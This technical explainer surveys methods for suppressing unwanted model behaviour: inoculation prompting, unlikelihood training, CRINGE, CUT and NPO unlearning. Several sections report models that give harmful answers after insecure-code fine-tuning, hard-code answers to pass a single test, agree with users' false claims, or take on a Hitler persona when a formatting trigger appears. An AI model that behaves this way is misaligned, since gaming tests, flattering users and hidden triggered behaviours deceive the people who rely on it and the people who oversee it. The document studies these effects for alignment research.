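The model trained on warnings probably produced flawed code because it had learned to write the warning as part of its answer, not because it failed to understand warnings. Every one of its outputs contained a warning. It had learned from its training data to answer a request with "DO NOT USE" followed by the flawed code. In conditional training, the developer supplies the label and the model isn't trained to write it. Here, the request contained nothing to tell the model which kind of code to write. This is like asking without a label in the worked example, which brings back the original mixture of good and bad answers.

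All the outputs had warnings, which is odd because the training data included clean code. Enkhbayar writes that the flawed code was a small fraction of the data, so a model that had simply learned the mixture should often have written clean code without a warning. Perhaps the test requests resembled the ones that came with flawed code in training. Without the exact proportions and prompts, it's hard to know how well the result would generalize to other data.

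Enkhbayar also examined the internal activity of another model, Gemma-2-2B, and found that the same features were active when it wrote flawed code with a warning and without one. He takes this as evidence that models don't separate describing a flaw from committing it. But the model was writing flawed code in both cases, so any feature that responds to such code should have been active in both.

### Asking for the bad behaviour in training

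Two papers from October 2025, both called *Inoculation Prompting*, report what looks like the opposite result. The method adds an instruction asking for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompt, but doesn't change the answers. It leaves the instruction out when the model is in use.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on solutions to mathematics problems written in Spanish and entirely in capitals. Without an added instruction, the model learned both habits. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model almost never used Spanish once the instruction was removed, but it still often wrote in capitals. It had learned to write capitalised English, although the fine-tuning data contained none.

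They also mixed Spanish answers with French ones and added the instruction only to the Spanish half. Without the instruction, the trained model answered in French. This is close to conditional training with a label on only the disliked answers, and the disliked behaviour did not appear when the label was absent.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in their own *Inoculation Prompting*, tried the method on faults that developers care about more. They trained Qwen-2-7B, a base model, on programs that hard-coded the answer to one visible test instead of solving the problem. When the training prompts asked for code that would pass only that test, the model later cheated less and wrote more correct programs than after training without the request. With two of the four instructions they tried, it also wrote more correct programs than before this training, although every program in its training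 data hard-coded the answer. The method also reduced toxic replies in a model trained on hostile Reddit comments.

Three differences between the methods help to explain why their results diverge.

| Method | Where the label is | Label at normal use | Clean examples in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional training | In the prompt | The good label replaces the bad one | Yes, with the good label |
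| Warning-framed code | In the answer | The model writes it | Yes, apparently without a label |
| Inoculation prompting | In the prompt | Absent | Often none |

The formula for conditional training doesn't determine how an inoculated model should behave in use, because the model's training data may contain no examples without the label. Its behaviour depends on how much the training generalises to unseen prompts.

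Tan and colleagues think that the bad behaviour spreads less when the instruction makes it unsurprising. As with copied text in chain of hindsight, a token that the model already expects produces only a small update. If an instruction to speak Spanish raises the probability of a Spanish opening from 0.01 to 0.95, training should change the model's general habits much less. In support of this, Wichers and colleagues found that instructions which drew out more of the bad behaviour before training usually suppressed it better afterwards, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four settings. A participant in the online discussion of *Inoculation prompting* goes further and suggests that the instruction works by making the model behave worse than the training data, so that training doesn't reinforce the bad character.

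This can't be the whole explanation. None of the instructions made Qwen-2-7B cheat before training, probably because a base model doesn't follow instructions well, but they still reduced cheating after training. The model may instead have learned to associate cheating with the instruction, as it would with any label.

Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, put irrelevant sentences, such as a fact about Venus, in the training prompts. In some of their seven set-ups, training with a fixed irrelevant sentence also suppressed the unwanted behaviour once the sentence was removed from the prompt. Removing anything that was always present in training can have this effect, and it can suppress wanted behaviour too. When they reworded the inoculation instruction thousands of ways, so that no fixed text marked the examples, the wanted behaviour usually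 came back, but in most set-ups so did the unwanted behaviour. They ran each condition with a single random seed, so individual comparisons are rough.

The content of the instruction also matters. Unrelated instructions worked much worse in Wichers and colleagues' tests. In *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining*, a study of three 6.9-billion-parameter models, strong inoculation cut the rate of broadly harmful answers from about 7% to 0.3% or less, and did better than placebo instructions.

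### What the label names, and what it leaves alone

Inoculation does not always suppress the behaviour shown in the data. Fine-tuning a model on insecure code can make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues trained a model on such code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant", which does not mention code. The harmful answers nearly disappeared, but the model still wrote insecure code without the instruction.

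Naming the behaviour isn't always enough either. Tan and colleagues also tested models trained on requests for insecure code for teaching purposes, which named the fault and put the label in the prompt. These models wrote insecure code in ordinary use about as often as models trained without that framing, so the position of the warnings may not fully explain Enkhbayar's result. The teaching framing may have had little effect because the requests varied in wording, which Riché and Warncke found weakens suppression, whereas Wichers and colleagues used a fixed instruction with their cheating programs.

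Finding an instruction that works takes some trial and error. In a test where a small model learned to agree with users' arithmetic, Wichers and colleagues got good results from "Behave as if the above solution is correct" and much worse ones from "Respond as if the above solution is correct". Mallen, one of their co-authors, notes that SFT seems to need specific instructions, while general ones have worked in Anthropic's reinforcement learning. Instruction-tuned models may also refuse such instructions. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that many instructions failed to elicit harmful behaviour at all, and that asking for "a villainous and wicked advisor" worked better than the alternatives.

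Suppressing a fault also doesn't teach the model the right behaviour. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* rebuilt the arithmetic test to rule out shortcuts and found that inoculated models rarely corrected a user's false claim. A model trained only on answers that agree with the user has no corrections to learn from. Conditional training has an advantage here because its "Good:" examples can include corrections.

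### How the behaviour gets out

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, used prompts resembling the training label to retest the models trained on insecure code for teaching purposes, which had seemed safe on general questions. GPT-4.1 trained this way gave almost no harmful answers to ordinary questions, but 7.1% of its answers were harmful when the question came with a note about preparing class materials. A model trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same note. GPT-4o, trained on the same insecure code, reached only 0.3%, so the size of the effect depends on the model.

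A prompt can trigger the bad behaviour without asking for it. After training with "You are a malicious, evil assistant", GPT-4.1 also gave harmful answers when the system prompt told it to be truthful. In another experiment, a model trained without inoculation identified as Hitler in 31% of its answers when asked its name in a particular format. Inoculation with "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" usually reduced this to 1% or less when the model was tested without a system prompt. The rate rose to nearly 100% with the original instruction in place, and it was also substantial under "Never adopt any unexpected characters", presumably because that instruction uses nearly the same words despite its opposite meaning.

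That result raises a concern about conditional training, where the good and bad labels are often opposites with the same form. But Dubiński and colleagues' inoculated models never learned how to respond to the opposite instruction, while conditional training provides many clean examples with the good label. Luo and colleagues' scores of 68.5% and 17.1% show that a model trained on two such labels can behave very differently under each. They tested mathematics, though, and a few percent of bad outputs under the good label matters more when those outputs are harmful answers than when they are wrong sums.

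Clean examples without labels protect less than they seem to. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% helpful conversation. Fewer than 0.4% of its answers to ordinary questions were harmful, but the rate was 22.3% when the system prompt asked for answers in a code-like format. The insecure code had no label, but the model used the format as one. A test that asked only ordinary questions would have missed the problem.

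Training a model on its own false answers, rather than another model's, led to fewer harmful answers in some cases. Dubiński and colleagues had GPT-4.1 give false answers to trivia questions under an inoculation instruction, then trained it on those answers with the same instruction. When they repeated the instruction after training, 11.6% of its answers to general questions were harmful, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's false answers. Prompts with a similar or opposite meaning no longer led to any harmful answers. The same change helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B.

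A developer using conditional training can check whether the bad behaviour is confined to the bad label by testing the model with the good label, no label, the bad label, and harmless prompts that resemble the bad label in wording or format. It also helps to make the labels reserved tokens that users can't type, because a user who can type "Bad:" into a prompt can use it to ask for the bad behaviour.

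## Lowering the probability of disliked text with the unlikelihood loss

A model trained with labels can still write the disliked answers, and the wrong prompt can bring them out. The unlikelihood loss acts on the text itself, by lowering the probability of chosen tokens. For a token with probability p, the loss is:

unlikelihood loss = -log(1 - p)

If the model gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.57, the loss is 0.84. Once the probability has fallen to 0.06, the loss is also 0.06, and further training can reduce it only slightly.

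### Token-level and sequence-level forms

Welleck and colleagues, who introduced this loss to stop a model from repeating itself, used it in two forms. The token-level form adds a penalty to ordinary training on human-written text. At each position, the model learns to predict the real next word (the target) and to avoid a set of unwanted words:

loss at one position = -log p(target) - alpha × (sum of log(1 - p(c)) over every unwanted token c)

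The mixing weight, alpha, sets the strength of the penalty. Welleck and colleagues treated every word that had already appeared in the text as unwanted, except the target. This rule is crude because it penalises "the" at nearly every position where "the" isn't the right word. They counted that as an advantage, since their model overused common words.

The token-level form penalises only predictions that follow human text. When generating, however, the model continues its own text, where one repetition makes the next more likely. The sequence-level form therefore gives the model 50 words of real text, has it write 100 more, and penalises each word that belongs to a repeated phrase. The loss has no target here, because nobody knows what the model should have written instead. Training alternates at random between these updates and ordinary ones.

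A disliked answer from a preference dataset resembles the sequence-level case because it is a complete text with no target at each position. But there is no rule like "penalise the repeats" to pick out the faulty words.

### What the loss does to the logits

The effect on each logit follows from the chain rule. Let p_c be the probability of the unwanted token. The slope of -log(1 - p_c) with respect to p_c is 1/(1 - p_c). Under the softmax, the slope of p_c is p_c(1 - p_c) with respect to its own logit and -p_c × p_j with respect to the logit of any other token j. Multiplying the slopes, and reversing the sign because training moves downhill, gives two pushes:

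push on the unwanted token = -p_c

push on any other token j = p_c × p_j / (1 - p_c)

The other tokens' probabilities add up to 1 - p_c, so their upward pushes add up to p_c. Each token's share of that total is proportional to its current probability.

Ordinary likelihood training raises the target's logit by one minus the target's probability and lowers every other token's logit by that token's probability. The table shows the effect of combining the likelihood and unlikelihood losses, with alpha set to 1, when the target has probability 0.3, an unwanted token 0.6 and a third token 0.1. The last two columns give the probabilities after one step of size 1 on the logits.

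| Token | Probability | Likelihood push | Unlikelihood push | Combined push | After likelihood only | After both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.30 | +0.70 | +0.45 | +1.15 | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| Unwanted | 0.60 | -0.60 | -0.60 | -1.20 | 0.32 | 0.15 |
| Other | 0.10 | -0.10 | +0.15 | +0.05 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

The penalty doubles the downward push on the unwanted token, adds to the upward push on the target, and turns the small downward push on the third token into a small upward one. Welleck and colleagues point out that with alpha at 1, this reversal happens whenever the unwanted token's probability is above 0.5. For other values of alpha the threshold is 1/(1 + alpha), so at an alpha of 4 it is 0.2.

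With a large alpha, this side effect can outweigh the intended one. Suppose the target "Canberra" has probability 0.05, the unwanted "Sydney" has 0.60, and "Melbourne" has the remaining 0.35. With alpha at 4, the pushes are +1.25 for Canberra, -3.00 for Sydney and +1.75 for Melbourne. One step raises Melbourne to 0.91 and Canberra to only 0.08, so the penalty has mostly moved probability from one wrong answer to another.

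*A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration* (2022) also points out that penalising several tokens at once may not lower the probability of every one. Suppose the target has probability 0.1, two unwanted tokens have probabilities 0.8 and 0.1, and alpha is again 1. The penalty on the likelier unwanted token pushes up all the other tokens, including the second unwanted one, which gets a net push of +0.20. After one step, its probability has risen from 0.10 to 0.18. The paper proposes treating only the most recent words as unwanted and using a different loss that adjusts only the target and the unwanted tokens.

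### Repetition in 2019

Welleck and colleagues trained a 16-layer model on about 100 million words of Wikipedia and measured how many four-word phrases in its continuations were repeats. Greedy search always takes the most likely next word, while beam search keeps several partial texts and returns the one with the highest overall probability. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts real text, and lower is better. A perplexity of 25 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 25 equally likely words.

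| Training | Repeats, greedy search | Repeats, beam search | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 44.2% | 52.3% | 25.64 |
| Token-level unlikelihood | 28.3% | 33.6% | 26.91 |
| Sequence-level unlikelihood | 13.7% | 1.9% | 25.42 |
| Both | 5.8% | 1.3% | 26.72 |

The figure for human text is 0.6%. Given an opening about a song with lyrics in several languages, the original model repeated "Portuguese, Portuguese" endlessly. After both kinds of unlikelihood training, it described the verses instead.

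The sequence-level loss reduced repetition more than the token-level loss did, without raising perplexity, and took only 1,500 extra updates. It probably works better partly because it trains on the model's own text and partly because it penalises only actual repeats instead of every earlier word. The same method cut repeats in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, from 50.6% to 4.2%.

Crowdworkers judged which of two continuations was more natural. When both models used beam search, which makes an ordinary model repeat itself most, they chose the fully trained unlikelihood model over the likelihood-only model 82% of the time. Its lead was much smaller after simple changes to how the likelihood-only model chose its words. The unlikelihood model won 59% of comparisons against nucleus sampling, which draws at random from the most likely words, and 60% against a rule that forbids repeating any four-word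 phrase, but neither result was statistically significant. Language researchers, who made fewer judgements, clearly favoured the unlikelihood model, choosing it 83% and 74% of the time respectively.

### Contradictions and overused words

Li, Roller and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*, came closer to training on disliked answers. They fine-tuned a Reddit-pretrained dialogue model on pairs of statements that people had labelled as consistent, unrelated (neutral) or contradictory. They used the ordinary loss on the consistent and neutral replies and penalised every token of the contradictory ones.

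Before this training, the model predicted contradictions more easily than neutral replies, with perplexities of 12.5 and 36.7, probably because a contradiction reuses so many of the same words. After training, the perplexities were 248.9 for contradictions and 39.4 for neutral replies. When Li and colleagues paired a neutral reply with a contradictory one, the model gave the neutral reply the lower perplexity 78% of the time, up from 18%. Perplexity on ordinary dialogue rose only from 11.4 to 11.9.

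The effect was weaker in full conversations, where the perplexity of contradictions rose from 35.9 to 63.5 and the model favoured neutral replies 70% of the time, up from 37%. The tests also only measured how the model scored replies it hadn't written, so they don't show that it contradicted itself less when writing its own.

In another experiment, Li and colleagues penalised words that the model used more often than people do. The results show the drawbacks of raising alpha. In the table, frequent words are the most common ones, which together make up 40% of human usage, and overlap measures how many words the model's reply shares with a human reply.

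| Alpha | Share of frequent words | Perplexity | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 49.1% | 11.4 | 0.199 |
| 1 | 48.3% | 11.4 | 0.200 |
| 10 | 45.9% | 11.9 | 0.201 |
| 100 | 43.0% | 12.5 | 0.190 |
| 1,000 | 39.9% | 14.4 | 0.174 |

Only the largest alpha lowered the model's rate to the human rate, and at that value its predictions and replies were both noticeably worse.

Li and colleagues used an alpha as large as 1,000, but they also multiplied each token's penalty by a weight, beta. Beta is the rate at which the model uses the word, times the logarithm of the ratio of that rate to the human rate. For a word that makes up 6% of the model's text and 5% of human text, beta is 0.06 × log(0.06/0.05), or about 0.011, so an alpha of 1,000 gives an effective weight of about 11. An alpha copied from one paper may therefore be far too strong or too weak in another set-up.

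### What replaced them

Both studies are now mostly of historical interest. Drawing words at random, as nucleus sampling does, greatly reduces repetition without any special training, as Welleck and colleagues acknowledge. It can also make refinements to the training matter less. In *Implicit Unlikelihood Training*, Lagutin, Gavrilov and Kalaidin (2021) fine-tuned GPT-2 with unlikelihood and then added reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for not repeating itself. In one set of runs with greedy search, adding reinforcement learning reduced repeats from 5.6% to between 0.5% and 0.9%. With nucleus sampling, the rate was 0.6% or 0.7% with or without reinforcement learning.

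Developers now use preference optimisation or reinforcement learning to reduce contradictions and other faults of content. Some of that work also judges individual tokens. *A Survey on Progress in LLM Alignment* (2025) describes reward models that score each token, and a method that turns small edits to an answer into token labels. Unlikelihood is still used as a baseline and as a component of newer methods. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) compares its own method with SFT, DPO and unlikelihood. Its unlikelihood baseline penalises the original answer when the prompt is negated, such as "Canberra" after "The capital of Australia is not".

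### Why penalising a whole answer goes wrong

The gradient of the unlikelihood loss with respect to an unwanted token's logit equals the token's probability, so the loss pushes down a token with probability 0.99 99 times as hard as one with probability 0.01. This is sensible if the token is a mistake, because a high-probability mistake needs the most correction. In a whole disliked answer, however, the most probable tokens are mostly grammar, punctuation and the second halves of names, so the loss pushes hardest on those.

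The next table shows the penalty applied to every token of "The capital is Sydney." The probabilities of the first three words multiply to 0.2, as in the earlier examples.

| Token | Probability | Push | Share of total push |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.25 | -0.25 | 7% |
| capital | 0.82 | -0.82 | 23% |
| is | 0.98 | -0.98 | 27% |
| Sydney | 0.57 | -0.57 | 16% |
| . | 0.97 | -0.97 | 27% |

Only 16% of the total falls on the mistake, "Sydney". The loss pushes down the probability of "is" much harder, although the right answer needs that word too.

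SFT on the liked answer doesn't cancel this out. Its push on "is" is 1 - p, or just 0.02, because the model already expects the word. With alpha at 1, the two losses together push "is" down by 0.96. They come into balance when 1 - p = alpha × p, which gives:

p = 1 / (1 + alpha)

At an alpha of 1, training would therefore settle on a probability of 0.5 for every token that the two answers share in the same context. The model would then reproduce a run of 20 such tokens about once in a million attempts. At an alpha of 0.01, each token would settle at 0.99, and the model would reproduce the run 82% of the time. Real answers soon diverge, after which their contexts differ, but a model generalises between similar contexts, so tokens shared after that point should also lose some probability.

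This calculation also suggests why people who penalise whole answers use a tiny alpha. Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) used 0.0001 in *Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning*, and say that a larger alpha can make gradients explode. The loss does go to infinity as p_c approaches 1, but the gradient on any single logit can't exceed alpha in size. For another token j, its size is alpha × p_c × p_j / (1 - p_c), and p_j can't be larger than 1 - p_c.

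The bigger problem is that the penalty acts on nearly every token at once. If a 100-token answer's tokens have an average probability of 0.9, the gradients on their logits add up to 10 in magnitude under SFT and 90 under unlikelihood.

Mu and colleagues' results show that little of the benefit may remain at such a small weight. They fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 mathematics models on 50,000 correct solutions by a stronger model. In a second version, they also penalised 50,000 wrong solutions to which the model being trained assigned especially high probability. Averaged over six tests, the penalty lowered the share of problems solved in a single attempt from 26.2% to 25.6% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 38.8% to 37.0% for the 7-billion-parameter one. After further reinforcement learning, the smaller model scored 29.0% with the penalty and 28.4% without it, while the larger one scored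 41.3% either way.

Tuning alpha also gave uneven results. Raising it from 0.0001 to 0.0003 cut the smaller model's score on the 2024 AIME from 35.4% to 26.7%, but at 0.0005 the score was 30.2%. This looks more like unstable training than a smooth trade-off.

Xu, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Reasons to Reject?*, developed a way to penalise only the faulty tokens of a flawed answer. When they penalised every token instead, training didn't converge and the model scored zero on both of their tests.

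This probably also helps explain why unlikelihood performed poorly as a baseline for chain of hindsight, since two summaries of the same post share names, facts and phrasing. But Liu and colleagues didn't test this explanation, for instance by penalising only the tokens that differ.

Penalising every token can sometimes work. Li and colleagues did this to contradictory replies with little harm, perhaps because the replies were short. They also had as many neutral replies as contradictory ones, to keep ordinary sentences likely.

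### Comparing answers and weighting tokens

The unlikelihood loss is most straightforward to apply when we know in advance which word is wrong. *An Analysis of the Utility of Explicit Negative Examples* (2020) trains models on grammar and applies the loss only to the incorrect word, such as "are" where the sentence needs "is".

If the liked and disliked answers are similar, a program can find the differences. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) uses an edit-distance algorithm, which finds the smallest set of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. For "The capital is Sydney" and "The capital is Canberra", it would pick out only the last word. The algorithm is much less useful for two answers that say different things in different words, because nearly everything is a difference.

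Penalizing a mistake that spans several tokens takes care even after the program has found it. According to the paper, the first token of a wrong passage usually has a low probability, and the later ones have a high probability because they follow naturally from the first. The unlikelihood loss therefore pushes hardest against the later tokens rather than the first, where the mistake begins.

Suppose the disliked answer is "Alice Springs", and the model assigns a probability of 0.02 to "Alice" and 0.99 to "Springs" once "Alice" is there. The penalty pushes "Springs" down about fifty times as hard as "Alice". The model learns not to write "Springs" after "Alice", even though the mistake was writing "Alice" in the first place. Penalising only the first token of each wrong passage would avoid this.

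A weight for each token gives finer control than a choice between penalising it and leaving it alone. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-level Adaptive Contrastive Learning for Knowledge Internalization in Dialogue Generation*, worked on dialogue models that receive a passage of background facts and tend to copy it out. In their tests, 55% of replies from one common model, BART-large, copied a run of 16 words or more from the passage, compared with 6.5% of human replies. A good reply needs some of the passage's words, so penalising all of them would be harmful. At each position they penalised only the word from the passage that the model was most likely to write next, provided it wasn't the target, and multiplied the penalty by:

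weight = cos((1 - p) × π) + 1

This is 0 when p is 0, 1 when p is 0.5 and 2 when p is 1, so it further increases the penalty on a copied token that has a high probability. That is useful when there is already good evidence that the token is wrong. Applied to a whole disliked answer, it would make matters worse by adding to the penalty on harmless tokens such as "is" and the full stop.

### CRINGE: choosing what to write instead

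The unlikelihood loss shares the freed probability among all other tokens. Adolphs, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *The CRINGE Loss*, instead compare each token of a disliked answer with one alternative. They take the k likeliest tokens at that position, leaving out the disliked one, and draw one at random in proportion to its probability. With s for a token's logit, the loss is:

CRINGE loss = log(1 + exp(s_disliked - s_alternative))

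The CRINGE loss draws an alternative from the model's likeliest tokens, then pushes the disliked token's logit down and the alternative's up by the same amount, p_disliked / (p_disliked + p_alternative). It leaves every other logit alone. If the disliked token is "Sydney", with a probability of 0.57, and the draw picks "Canberra" at 0.35, the push is 0.57/0.92, or 0.62. "Melbourne" would be pushed up only if a draw picked it. Because the alternative comes from the model itself, the method depends on the model already having something better among its likeliest tokens, as Adolphs and colleagues acknowledge.

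They tested the loss on dialogue models of 400 million and 2.7 billion parameters. In the table, the safe and consistent columns give the percentage of replies that a classifier accepted. The last column measures word overlap with human replies in conversations on many subjects.

| Method | Safe | Consistent | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disliked replies | 59.4 | 79.3 | 14.9 |
| Unlikelihood | 86.7 | 92.3 | 17.5 |
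| CRINGE, one round | 94.5 | 95.3 | 17.8 |
| CRINGE, repeated | 99.9 | 96.5 | 17.8 |

In the repeated version, the model wrote new replies, a classifier labelled them good or bad, and the model trained again on the larger set. The same classifier also did the final scoring for safety, which inflates the 99.9% result, though a check with a different safety tool also favoured CRINGE. The comparison after one round is fairer, and it showed CRINGE clearly ahead of unlikelihood on safety and slightly ahead elsewhere.

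The scores in the unlikelihood row are for replies that the models wrote themselves, so they supply some of the evidence missing from Li and colleagues' work. Unlikelihood training reduced contradictions in generated text without making the models' replies in ordinary conversation worse.

CRINGE still penalises every token of the disliked reply, whether or not that token is at fault, and the push is again largest where the model is most confident. If the model gives "is" a probability of 0.98 and the alternative token 0.01, the push against "is" is 0.99. CRINGE only gives more control over which token replaces the penalised one.

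### CUT: letting a criticism point to the mistake

Xu and colleagues' method, contrastive unlikelihood training (CUT), does select tokens. It starts from a written criticism, such as "This names the wrong city", and identifies the criticized words using the model being trained.

The model reads the question together with the criticism, and the program records the probability it gives to each token of the flawed answer. The program then repeats this with false praise in place of the criticism. Most tokens are about as likely either way, but a token that matches the criticism should be more likely after the criticism than after the praise. CUT marks a token as faulty if:

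p(token | criticism) > lambda × p(token | praise)

Lambda is a setting that controls how readily CUT marks tokens. Suppose it is 1.2. If "is" has a probability of 0.98 after both the criticism and the praise, CUT leaves it unmarked, because 0.98 is less than 1.2 × 0.98, or about 1.18. If "Sydney" has a probability of 0.75 after the criticism and 0.40 after the praise, CUT marks it, because 0.75 is more than 1.2 × 0.40, or 0.48.

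CUT applies the unlikelihood penalty to the marked tokens, with a larger weight on those that were very likely after the criticism. It applies the ordinary loss to the unmarked tokens of the same flawed answer, so training raises the probability of "The capital is" and lowers that of "Sydney". CUT also adds a second term for conditional training, which uses flawed answers with their criticisms in the prompt and satisfactory answers without any criticism.

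The ablations separate the effects of the two terms. Llama 2 Chat, a 13-billion-parameter model already trained to follow instructions, scored 45.4% on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions. Conditional training alone lowered the score to 39.0%, while full CUT raised it to 52.6%. CUT without the extra weight on the most likely tokens scored 48.8%. On this test at least, the selective penalty more than offset the harm from training on labelled flawed answers.

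The headline result is less convincing because the training set put the competing methods in a weak position. Using 1,317 criticised answers and a version of Llama 2 with no instruction training, CUT raised the model's win rate against an older OpenAI model from 1.9% to 61.1%, while the best competing method reached 10.2%. The training set contained no satisfactory answers, but CUT could at least learn to answer questions from the unmarked parts of the flawed ones.

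CUT raised the chat version's win rate from 81.1% to 90.7%, compared with 83.2% for DPO trained on the original answers and the model's own revisions of them. After four rounds in which GPT-4 criticized the model's own answers, the win rate reached 91.7%, and a fifth round lowered it slightly. For Llama 3 8B, a newer model, the win rate rose only from 93.8% to 94.1%. That test left little room for improvement, but the model's TruthfulQA score, which had much more room to rise, also barely changed, from 51.65% to 51.82%. CUT may have helped mainly with faults that better-trained models no longer have.

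CUT also depends on comments that identify real errors. It did poorly with the comments in UltraFeedback, which tend to be positive, until Xu and colleagues had GPT-4 write more critical ones. When they trained their own 13-billion-parameter judge and added examples from mathematics and reasoning, it produced comments such as "The original answer 100 is incorrect. The correct answer should be 100." A comment like that would lead CUT to penalise a correct answer.

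*Refining Positive and Toxic Samples for Dual Safety Self-Alignment of LLMs* (2025) combines SFT on safe answers with the unlikelihood loss on severely toxic ones. It too calculates the penalty token by token, to avoid suppressing the harmless words in a toxic answer.

### A gate that needs no criticism

The most developed recent version comes from Pei, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Negative Self-Distillation*, who use neither criticisms nor right answers. The model writes a solution to a mathematics problem, then writes an instruction that would encourage flawed reasoning on it, such as one to act as a careless reasoner. A frozen copy of the model scores each token of the solution with and without that instruction. As in CUT, the tokens that matter are the ones whose probability changes with the context:

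gate = p(token | careless instruction) - p(token), or zero if this is negative

If the careless instruction raises the probability of a token that jumps to a conclusion from 0.10 to 0.40, the token's gate is 0.30. A full stop whose probability rises from 0.980 to 0.985 has a gate of 0.005, so it gets almost no penalty, and a token whose probability falls gets none.

Pei and colleagues also replace the penalty with gate / (2 - p) for each token, where p is the current model's probability for that token. Differentiating this as before gives a downward push of gate × p(1 - p) / (2 - p)². The table compares this push with that of plain unlikelihood, taking the gate as 1.

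| Probability | Unlikelihood push | Bounded push |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.003 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.111 |
| 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.125 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.010 |

The bounded push is largest when a token's probability is two thirds and shrinks above that, so it has little effect on the near-certain tokens that plain unlikelihood pushes down most. Unfortunately, it also does little to correct near-certain mistakes. A second term in the loss keeps the model close to its frozen copy, and without it training became unstable after about 120 steps.

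The method raised average accuracy on seven mathematics tests by 2.3 points for Qwen3-1.7B, 7.5 for Qwen3-4B and 6.0 for Qwen3-8B. On the 2024 AIME, Qwen3-4B improved from 23.8% to 35.8%. A competing method, which trained each model to imitate the reasoning it produced after seeing the right answer, gained 0.3 to 1.1 points on average.

These are good results for a method that uses no labelled answers, but it isn't clear that they come from finding flawed reasoning. The method worked nearly as well when Pei and colleagues replaced the careless instruction with irrelevant Wikipedia articles, which could hardly help identify the errors in a solution.

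The gate isn't very selective either. Pei and colleagues divided tokens into those that carry the reasoning and those that are only style, and the gate still gave the style tokens between 2.6 and 3.5 times as much weight on average. (For the competing method's loss, the figure was 5.4.)

Another explanation is that the penalty discouraged the model from settling on an answer too early. After training, the 4-billion-parameter model used words such as "Wait", which often come before a correction, 7.5 times per answer instead of 3.6. The main tests ran with Qwen3's long-reasoning mode off, which left the model more to gain from checking its work. But Pei and colleagues report that their method also beat the others with that mode on.

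Developers can check any of these selection rules before training. They can mark the faulty words in a few dozen disliked answers by hand, calculate the push on every token, and find what share of the total falls on the marked words. Without selection, that share was 16% for the Sydney answer.

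## Limiting the push with a reference model, and finding where the probability goes

A more direct penalty than unlikelihood is to minimise the log-likelihood of the disliked answer. Combined with SFT on the liked answer, this gives log-likelihood subtraction, where alpha sets the strength of the penalty:

loss = -log p(liked) + alpha × log p(disliked)

With alpha at 1, the penalty pushes each disliked token's logit down by 1 - p, where p is the token's probability, and pushes every other token's logit up by that other token's own probability. If "Sydney" has a probability of 0.57, the downward push is 0.43. When the probability falls to 0.01, the push grows to 0.99, whereas the unlikelihood loss would push by only 0.01. The penalty doesn't stop pushing at any point, because log p has no lower bound.

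The same formula changes which words of a disliked answer get the largest push. In "The capital is Sydney.", the near-certain "is" now gets a push of only 0.02, and the share of the total push on "Sydney" rises from 16% to 30%. But "The", with a probability of 0.25, gets 53%, because the model could have started its answer in other ways.

Papers don't always distinguish between the two penalties. The "Unlikelihood" baseline in *Direct Preference Optimization* is log-likelihood subtraction, with alpha between 0 and 1, so its results are weak evidence about the -log(1 - p) penalty.

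### A penalty that fades

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, studied the penalty without any liked answers, as a way to make a model forget part of its training data. They found that the model soon collapsed into gibberish. Their replacement, NPO, compares the probability p of the whole disliked answer with the probability p_ref that a frozen reference model gives it:

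NPO loss = (2 / beta) × log(1 + (p / p_ref)^beta)

This loss can't go below zero. Its gradient is the gradient of log p multiplied by a weight:

weight = 2 × p^beta / (p^beta + p_ref^beta)

At the start, p equals p_ref, so the weight is 1 and NPO pushes exactly as hard as plain minimisation of log p. The weight then shrinks as the answer becomes less likely, at a rate that depends on beta.

| Fall in the answer's log-probability | Weight, beta 0.01 | Weight, beta 0.1 | Weight, beta 0.5 |
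|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.01 |
| 20 | 0.90 | 0.24 | 0.00 |
| 50 | 0.76 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

As beta approaches zero, the weight stays at 1 and NPO turns back into the plain penalty.

The fall is measured over the whole answer, so the same beta has very different effects on short and long answers. In an answer of 200 tokens, a fall of 50 leaves the typical token with 78% of its former probability, and at a beta of 0.1 the push is already close to zero. For a one-word answer such as "Sydney", going from 0.57 to 0.06 is a fall of only 2.3, and the weight is still 0.89. A developer with very short disliked answers needs a larger beta, or the reference model will hardly limit the push.

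Zhang and colleagues prove that, in a simple classifier, the plain penalty moves the weights away from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps, while NPO moves them in proportion to the logarithm of that number. The table shows roughly why, since at a beta of 0.1 each further fall of 10 in log-probability eventually takes about 2.7 times as many steps as the one before.

They tested this on TOFU, a benchmark of 200 invented authors with 20 questions and answers about each. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on all the authors and then tried to make it forget some of them. Forgetting counted as meaningful if a statistical test found no clear difference between the resulting model and one that had never trained on the forgotten authors. When the task was to forget 1% of the authors, the plain penalty came closest to that standard after six updates and then got drastically worse.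 Stopping early would help, but the right moment varied from task to task with no visible pattern. When the task was to forget 10%, only NPO combined with ordinary training on the remaining authors passed the test while keeping most of the model's general ability.

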